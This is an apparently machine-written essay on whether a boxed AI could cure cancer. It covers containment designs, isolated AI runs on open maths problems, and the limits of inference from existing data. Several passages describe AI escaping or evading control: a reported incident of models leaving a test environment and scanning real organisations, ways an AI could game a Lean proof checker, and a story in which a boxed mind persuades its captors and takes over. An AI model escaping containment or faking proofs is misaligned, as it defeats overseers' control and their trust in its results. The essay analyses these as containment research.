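# Could a boxed AI solve hard open problems such as curing cancer?

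## What a boxed AI is and what a solution requires

A boxed AI is an artificial intelligence that its developers run in isolation, limiting what it can read, do and send out. People usually suggest boxing as a way to benefit from a very capable AI that might be dangerous while keeping it contained. For example, developers could run the AI without an internet connection or robots and ask it for a cure for cancer.

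Most of the literature on boxed AI is about whether the box would contain the AI. Whether a boxed AI could cure cancer is a separate question, and the answer depends at least as much on how cancer research works as on how AI works.

### Boxes, oracles and containment

Containment is the practice of preventing harm by limiting what an AI can reach and affect, whatever its goals are. Developers can therefore use it even when they cannot tell what an AI wants. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An AI can be boxed without being an oracle, since it might write programs and run simulations that nobody asked for, and an oracle could be unboxed if its owners let it read the whole internet. The cure-for-cancer proposal combines the two, with an isolated AI that only answers questions.

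In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered raising AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He judged a perfect version "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI with no effect on people is no use to them, but he still recommended virtual worlds for early systems as safer than the alternatives. He listed curing disease among the things a confined AI could promise in exchange for its release. He also thought that a leakproof box would have to keep out information about humans, which is a problem for cancer research because it consists largely of such information.

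Armstrong and his co-authors were less strict about input. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists physical precautions, including a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), a concrete bunker, explosives that a person can set off, and giving the AI no limbs or machinery. It also lists ways to restrict information. The developers might limit the AI's answers to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", or reset it after every run so that it cannot carry a plan from one question to the next. The paper ranks limits on input low because a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question. If that is right, withholding tumour records from the AI would add little safety. On Chalmers's view, however, each extra record would help the AI a little in planning its escape. The two positions have never been properly reconciled, so a cancer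 project would have to choose between them.

The companion paper also argues that, apart from their confinement, oracles are preferable because their builders would have far less to specify. Libertarians and communists would want different values in an AI that acts on its own, but they could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) approached containment as a computer security problem. They used "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably and distinguished light, medium and heavy grades. They worried that researchers who found a container too annoying would break something important to get around it. They said containment was not a long-term solution and wanted it for testing, so that an AI's makers could examine it and try to give it better goals.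 Using a boxed AI to cure cancer would be more demanding, because the AI would have to stay contained throughout productive work that could take years.

### What a box takes away

"Boxed" can describe anything from a chatbot without web search to a machine in a bunker that is allowed to output only "yes" or "no". It helps to sort the restrictions by what they remove and to note what the AI can still do under each one.

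| What the box removes | What the AI can no longer do | What it may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Live network access | Search the web, fetch new data, contact anyone outside | A library that its developers copied in beforehand |
| Tools | Run code, query databases, use simulation software | Its own step-by-step reasoning |
| Control of physical equipment | Operate laboratory robots, order supplies | People who carry out the experiments it proposes |
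| Knowledge | Draw on subjects that developers left out of its training | Whatever it can infer from neighbouring subjects |
| Permitted topics | Answer on subjects that developers forbid | The underlying knowledge, for other questions |
| Length of answers | Send a full report, or perhaps anything beyond one word | As much thought as it likes behind the short answer |
| Computing time | Work on a problem past a fixed budget | A fresh attempt, if people allow one |

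Laboratories apply these restrictions piecemeal. When they test for dangerous abilities, they typically restrict access to the live network, so that a model can try to break into practice targets without touching anyone's real computers. They generally let the model keep its tools, because they want to see what it does with them. The isolation can fail. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a technical fault had let models out of a test environment and onto the internet, where they scanned the systems of three real organisations. The company then suspended tests of that kind and hired independent auditors to check its isolation, according to *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026), in the Russian magazine Профиль.

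Public AI products are barely boxed. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can search the web and run code, and any limits their developers set on answer length or computing time are mostly meant to save money. For safety, the developers restrict topics, above all weapons, and this is the restriction closest to medicine. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests each new model for dangerous abilities, said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that the capabilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the ones it would use to help make vaccines.

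### Six stages between a question and a cure

Six things must go right for an AI, boxed or not, to help a patient whose tumour has stopped responding to a drug.

Curing cancer requires information such as published studies, genetic sequences, patients' records, and biopsies of tumours that did and did not respond to treatment. The AI has to reason from those facts to an explanation and a possible remedy. Because the explanation may be wrong, somebody has to test the remedy on cells and animals. The AI then uses the results to revise its idea and propose the next test. This cycle, the experimental loop, may repeat many times before it produces anything useful. Next, the AI has to give an answer that people can act on, such as the structure of a molecule, with instructions for making it and a description of the patients it should suit. People have to check that answer, which in medicine mainly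 means clinical trials. Finally, factories have to make the drug, regulators have to approve it, and doctors have to prescribe it.

A mathematical proof requires much less than a cure for cancer. The necessary information is in books, experiments are usually unnecessary, and a computer program can check the proof if it is written in a form the program can read.

Each restriction affects particular stages. Cutting the network or removing knowledge first limits the information the AI has, while limits on tools and computing time weaken its reasoning. An AI that can't control equipment can still take part in experiments, but only at the speed of the people who run them. A cap on the length of answers may leave it without enough room to describe a cure it has found. Restrictions affect checking and use only indirectly, because people do most of that work outside the box anyway. For instance,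 if the AI can give only a one-word answer, the people checking it have nothing to examine.

### The cost of a restriction

The loss from a restriction is the difference between what an AI achieves without it and what the same AI achieves with it. Without this definition, people would blame the box for delays it did not cause.

For example, suppose an unrestricted AI would need one year of reasoning and nine years of laboratory work and trials to get a drug to patients. Inside a box, the reasoning takes two years, and slower communication with the laboratory adds another year. The drug reaches patients after twelve years, and the restrictions account for two of them.

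Those ten years represent limits that any intelligence would face. An August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, gives several. Cells take time to divide, and mice take time to breed. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and nobody can watch those same cells evolve. A trial that has to establish whether patients stay in complete remission for five years takes at least five years. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotech company NewLimit, told Transformer that biomedicine will end up limited by the ability to gather useful observations as well as by cleverness.

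The two sorts of limit are less distinct than the arithmetic makes them look. How long a trial takes depends partly on its endpoint, the outcome it measures. If a chemical marker in the blood reliably predicted survival, trials could measure the marker instead and finish sooner, and a capable AI might help to find one. But showing that a marker works requires human trials, which for now run at their present pace. So some of what looks like a law of nature is a limit of current methods, which an AI could gradually reduce. The question at each stage is whether a boxed AI could do this as well as a free one.

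The effect of one restriction can depend on the others. Losing access to the live network may reduce what an AI can do very little if it has a good library inside the box, but a great deal if its developers have removed the library too. The loss is measured against what the same AI could do without restrictions, so a sufficiently capable system could lose nine tenths of what it might have done and still outperform every human research group.

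### What "curing cancer" could mean

Cancer is a group of more than 200 diseases, which affect different combinations of cell types and body parts. Even a cancer named after one body part can affect others. According to Transformer, a breast tumour sends out proteins that travel through the bloodstream and make other organs more receptive to its cells before any have spread. Unlike illnesses such as sickle cell anaemia, most cancers are not caused by a single molecular fault.

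A request for "the cure" could refer to several different results. The most modest is a new drug that gives patients with one kind of tumour some extra months. A reliable cure for a single type of cancer would be a much greater achievement. Treatments that turn most cancers into conditions people live with would be greater still, and the most ambitious result is that cancer, which now kills more than 188,000 people a week, no longer kills anyone. A boxed AI might achieve the first of these without coming close to the last. Few people who say that AI will or will not cure cancer specify which result they mean, though they should.

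When people talk about curing a disease, they often have something like hepatitis C in mind. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* summarised a post in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs arrived that cure about 95 per cent of patients. Those drugs attack one virus. No similar treatment exists for cancer, which is 200 diseases that arise from the patient's own cells.

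### The predictions and the dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies have promised cures for years. In "Abundant Intelligence", a blog post arguing for building data centres, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." This tentative claim is about reasoning, since figuring out how to cure cancer means reaching an answer that still has to be checked and used.

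In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. The forecast was conditional on powerful AI existing, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out, and it set different goals for different diseases. He has also conceded that cancer is especially hard to eradicate because it is so varied and adapts. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. He attributed this to the limits of current models, of researchers' ability to use them, and of the infrastructure around research.

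Dario Amodei wrote on X on 15 August that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* quoted his remedy: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." No drug described as AI-discovered was on the market at the time.

On 10 November, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and he thought this would take less than a decade. In their letter to investors, the founders wrote more cautiously of AI "potentially curing" such diseases (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*). In the video, Amodei kept the decade from the 2024 essay but dropped the condition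 that powerful AI must arrive first, unless he believes it already has.

Karl Lauterbach, a physician and Germany's former health minister, called Amodei's timeline impossible. Guzmán's *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* reports that he accepted that AI can contribute to treating these diseases, but wondered whether people like Amodei knew so little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public. Yet as minister, Lauterbach had predicted that medicine would essentially cure cancer and dementia, or at least make them rare, within 20 to 30 years, partly thanks to AI, according to ExtremNews' *Lauterbach*. His timeline was two or three times as long as Amodei's. That difference matters, especially to anyone ill now, but it is smaller than the word "impossible" suggests.

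Many of the best-known critics of Amodei's prediction run drug companies, although headlines described the pushback as coming from doctors. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought the prediction "not likely". He wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and that randomised proof in humans takes the longest. Kalinic collected his reply and several others in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has called such timelines "complete BS" and said that his company tried about 50 AI firms on some 10,000 compounds, and none of the firms produced a working drug on its own. That result is weaker evidence about later AI than about the AI of the time. A stronger objection, if the figure is correct, is an anonymous X user's claim that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of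 14 years from first human test to American approval. At that pace, a drug that entered its first trial on the day of the video would miss Amodei's deadline by four years.

This dispute concerns AI that can work with whatever laboratories and partners its makers can find, rather than a boxed AI. Anthropic, for example, has bought several biotech start-ups and begun its own drug discovery. Still, whether a box would matter depends partly on who is right. The obstacles Ricks named, missing data and the slow work of proving treatments in humans, would delay even an unrestricted AI, so if they are the main ones, a box would add little delay. Amodei expects AI to get through decades of biology by proposing experiments and interpreting the results very quickly. If he is right, anything that slows communication between the AI and the laboratory would considerably delay the research.

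## Open problems in mathematics solved in isolation

If a box slows an AI down mainly by keeping it from using a laboratory, it should do little to slow its work in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Evidence on this comes from 2026, when AI companies and outside researchers tried several models on unsolved mathematical problems under conditions close to boxing. The problems were self-contained, meaning that reasoning and computation alone are enough to solve them and check the answers.

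### The Navier–Stokes problem

The best-known case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here), they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and the second means the fluid cannot be compressed.

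Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out and might always prevent a blow-up. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

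The official Navier–Stokes problem, which Smithsonian Magazine described as a yes-or-no question, consists of four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that a flow can break down in those same two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. That answers the question the Clay Institute asked, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. A and C could both be true, because only C allows such a force.

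In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In this solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The fluid's total energy stays finite throughout.

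### The run of September 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new model, which they had been training since 28 August, on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

OpenAI ran the model as a system of agents, which are copies of the model that work for long periods, use tools and message each other. The agents could run code and read a saved version of the internet. OpenAI says it kept up the monitoring and isolation that it applies to all tests of its most advanced models. It did not describe the isolation further, and the Anthropic models that got onto the internet that summer had also been in a supposedly isolated test. If OpenAI's description is right, this box was not very restrictive.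 The agents had no access to the live internet, but they still had their tools, a huge library, an enormous amount of computing time and the ability to give full-length answers.

The researchers steered the agents a good deal. They gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so different groups were trying to prove opposite things. They also set easier problems as a warm-up. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up without an outside force, which surprised the researchers.

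After that success, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to read. Partway through, they replaced the model with a further-trained version. They encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

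That group contained about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model produces). The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems.

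OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

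Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the researchers supplied the key mathematical idea. But they chose the problems, read the intermediate results and moved ideas between groups, so a lot of information passed in and out of the box during those 88 hours. That exchange would have been impossible if the box could output only "yes" or "no".

### How mathematicians received the proof

OpenAI published a written proof and the Lean version on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct, and called the proof by far the most important an AI had produced, if it held up. About two days later, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the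 proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. But they were finding it very hard to learn anything from its 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. In a CNN report carried by KSL, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the experience to skipping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten.

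Most researchers wanted more than the answer to the prize question. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could give people new tools for complicated flows, and so better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. The proof may yet lead to that, but people would have to do much of the remaining work outside the box, by reading and rewriting the proof.

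### The dispute over whose ideas were inside

Buckmaster was also one of the people behind the rumour. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, they published this the night before OpenAI's announcement, along with results on two related sets of equations and Lean versions of the proofs.

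The pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex. In a statement that Willison quoted, Buckmaster wrote that he had asked OpenAI whether the new model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that de-identified data from their use of its products was "unlikely" to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

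Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. In *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, Popular AI (2026) found no evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's private work.

Comparing the proofs does not settle the matter either. OpenAI's Euler proof involves no outside force, and Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, said the model had used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The model could have learned this method, called "forcing", without copying theirs, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed it. Researchers had also been getting closer to solving Navier–Stokes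 for years, and Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

Cutting a boxed AI's network access only stops information from arriving during a run. Anything the model was trained on is already inside, and that may include unpublished work by people who never meant to contribute. So when an isolated AI solves a problem, that doesn't show what it could have done without other people's recent ideas. This is mildly good news for anyone who wants a boxed AI to be productive, since training can replace much of the live internet. It also suggests that an AI sealed for years would become less useful, because it couldn't learn the ideas people published in the meantime.

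OpenAI's researchers chose their targets partly because they had heard a rumour that somebody else had succeeded. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A boxed AI doesn't hear such rumours, so it depends on people to point it at problems that are ready to be solved.

### Searching for a proof with the checker inside

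OpenAI formalised its proof after finding it. In other projects, the AI has Lean inside the box from the start and can check its work without asking anyone.

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user states it and then gives commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler claims until nothing is left to prove. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user starts with two numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, and has to show that a + b is twice some whole number. The user supplies m + n as that number with one tactic, which leaves the claim that a + b = 2(m + n). A second tactic proves this claim by algebra. Lean turns the tactics into a detailed proof, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier theorems. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library.

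In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested AI on open problems in this way on a large scale. They reasoned that language models are too unreliable for mathematicians to trust, and that writing the proofs in Lean would get round this. A search of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. People give the AI an open conjecture as a statement in Lean.
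2. The AI thinks of an approach and writes part of a proof, marking the gaps with the placeholder "sorry".
3. Lean reports which steps fail and what remains to be proved.
4. The AI repairs the faulty steps, fills in gaps or gives up on the approach and tries another.
5. The search ends when Lean accepts a proof with no gaps, or when the budget runs out.

If the AI comes to suspect that the conjecture is false, it can try to prove the opposite instead.

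AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, searches more methodically. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, it first learned from human-written Lean proofs which tactic tends to come next. It then builds a tree in which each branch is a tactic and each branching point is a state of the unfinished proof. When a tactic splits a claim into several parts that all need proving, AlphaProof starts with the part that looks hardest, because the longest branch determines how long the whole proof takes.

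This is a complete experimental loop in which Lean replaces the laboratory, and it needs no person or connection to the outside world.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 353 formal statements taken from problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and it settled just nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

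### What Lean leaves unchecked

In Problem 741, for example, the ambiguity comes from the term "density", which means roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a given set. Density has several exact definitions, and the problem did not specify one. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the question mathematicians were asking.

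An AI might also cheat, on purpose or by accident. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conclusion to its assumptions, or switch off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator runs in a container (a sealed-off computing environment) that the AI cannot alter. It compares the AI's theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, forbids any assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones, and has the kernel recheck the whole proof. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the container. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false proofs to get through only very rarely.

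Lean also does not check whether a proof is new, important or readable. The second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, needed 30 expert referees to judge those qualities by hand in 39 submissions.

Writing a proof in Lean can also be far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain. An AI that has to deliver its answers in Lean may therefore fail to deliver a proof it has found.

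### Other successes, and many failures

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra produced the arguments using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total at the public rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote all ten arguments in Lean. One result gives new limits on how densely balls of equal size can fill a space of many dimensions. Another is relevant to the security of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

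Experts who read the nearly 250 pages complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the problems for at least a decade. The complaint doesn't make the proofs wrong, but as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, the AI's originality is harder to establish than its correctness.

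OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each. Such failures rarely get announced, and Tao has complained that this makes it impossible to work out a success rate.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tried to fix this by choosing the problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no network access, which made their box stricter than OpenAI's. It contained Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers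 dated up to 2022.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with bigger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Erdős problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
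| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if every selection of members has a different sum, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}. Doubling each time gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the set. Some sets do better, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists, using a clever linear algebra construction that required nothing from outside the box.

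Reaching all five solutions cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Most of the other 63 problems also got repeated attempts, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The Next Web reported that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AIs had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, many through that release.

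### The cost of removing search and tools

The cleanest way to measure how much isolation hurts a model's performance would be to run the same model on the same open problems twice, once in a box and once with live internet access and every available tool. The closest published comparison uses OEIS Open, a collection of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Researchers tested models on these conjectures with and without the offline library of papers. They also compared a basic agent with minimal tools to a fuller one that could keep notes and delegate work to other agents. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither the library nor the fuller agent made any difference to accuracy.

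That result is striking but limited in scope. The basic agent still had some tools, and the library was a saved copy, so the comparison did not test live search. The conjectures are also of uncertain importance, and deeper problems may depend more on other people's work. The most likely reason the library didn't help is that the models had already learned most of its contents. Its papers stop in 2022, while the training data of the models Epoch tested runs as late as June 2026.

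A live search would help most where somebody has already solved the problem. In one project, an AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open and human experts assessed the results. The project's 13 successes, which people sometimes quote as a success rate of 13 in 700, include solutions that it found in existing papers (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Without a search, a boxed AI could waste days on a problem that has already been solved, but people can avoid this by checking the literature before handing the problem over.

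Losing tools probably hurts an AI's ability to check proofs more than its ability to come up with them. After OpenAI announced its ten results, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove one of them in an ordinary chat window, according to a comment that thezvi quoted. This is weak evidence, because chat assistants can often search the web and the answer was public by then. Still, the Navier–Stokes agents finished their argument before Astra translated it into Lean, so they didn't need a formal proof to find it. OpenAI might have lost little by keeping Lean outside the box and running it afterwards. Without Lean at all, experts would have had to read 166 difficult pages to check the result, and in a large search they would have to check every promising attempt this way.

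The budget was the restriction that demonstrably limited results. Under Epoch's $300 limit, the model failed to solve three problems that it solved in the same kind of box when allowed more money or more attempts. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, so a tight limit on computing time would have prevented it, no matter how good the library inside the box was.

Isolation therefore takes away little that an AI needs to solve self-contained problems, as long as it has a good library, a way to check its work and plenty of computing time. Everything relevant to Erdős's first problem follows from the rules of arithmetic, which the AI has inside the box. Internet access might have given Astra a useful idea from another mathematician, but the problem didn't require any measurements from outside.

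## What existing data can reveal about cancer

Cancer research requires measurements from outside the box, but people have already made many of them. Laboratories have sequenced the genes of tens of thousands of tumours, tested drugs on hundreds of cancer cell lines and published millions of papers. Developers could copy much of this into the box. An AI that thought about it harder than any person can might find treatments researchers have missed, though people have disagreed for years about how much it could find.

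### How much a powerful mind could infer

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. After years of work, scientists are left with two theories. One is that the grid is a flattened picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a simple rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the picture theory and rule out the other.

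In this story, humanity is the boxed AI, living in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent. People work out the aliens' physics and psychology from the grids, talk the aliens into granting internet access, have proteins made in the aliens' laboratories and take over, all in three days of the aliens' time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. Even within that limit, 20 bits could in the best case narrow a million equally likely theories down to one, and a human genome contains about six billion bits.

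In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". Curing cancer was one of his examples. He argued that no intelligence could learn how the body works just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. More data would have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years however fast the AI thinks. Kelly was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In it, an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has a working nanodevice two days later.

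The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the falling apple in a 2023 essay. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. On a webcam they fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's claim that masses attract. The AI could explain the fall equally well by supposing that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The essay opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made without any law of gravitation in the code.

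Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one. titotal attacked a stronger claim, and admitted that other readings were possible. The weaker claim may well be true, but it would not be enough for medicine. A doctor can't treat a patient with a list of a thousand possible explanations, even if the right one is on it. Even in Yudkowsky's story, a civilisation full of Einsteins could not choose between its last two theories until more data arrived. A good list would still save a lot of laboratory work, because researchers could use it to decide what to test first.

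### When two theories fit the same measurements

Suppose researchers measure two genes, A and B, in 100 tumours. Each gene is either active or inactive, and an active B makes the tumour grow. The two genes usually match, which has two simple explanations. One is that A is active in half the tumours and controls B, which matches it nine times out of ten. The other is that B is active in half the tumours and controls A, which matches it nine times out of ten.

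| Explanation | Both active | Only A active | Only B active | Neither active | B active after a drug switches A off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| B controls A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Before treatment, the two explanations predict the same measurements. But a drug that switches A off would cut the number of tumours with an active B from 50 to 10 if A controls B, and leave it at 50 if B controls A.

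Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why thinking harder doesn't help here. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and data D:

P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)]

The left-hand side is the odds between the theories after seeing the data, and the last term is the odds beforehand. The data are equally probable under both theories, so the middle term equals 1 and the odds don't change. Measuring a million more tumours the same way would make our estimates of the proportions more precise but would not reveal which gene is in control.

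An AI could still favour one theory because it is simpler. Yudkowsky relies on this when he argues that the physics of our universe is not very complicated, so the true laws should stand out among the theories that fit the data. Simplicity helps less in biology. "A controls B" is no simpler than "B controls A", and evolution does not select mechanisms for being easy to describe.

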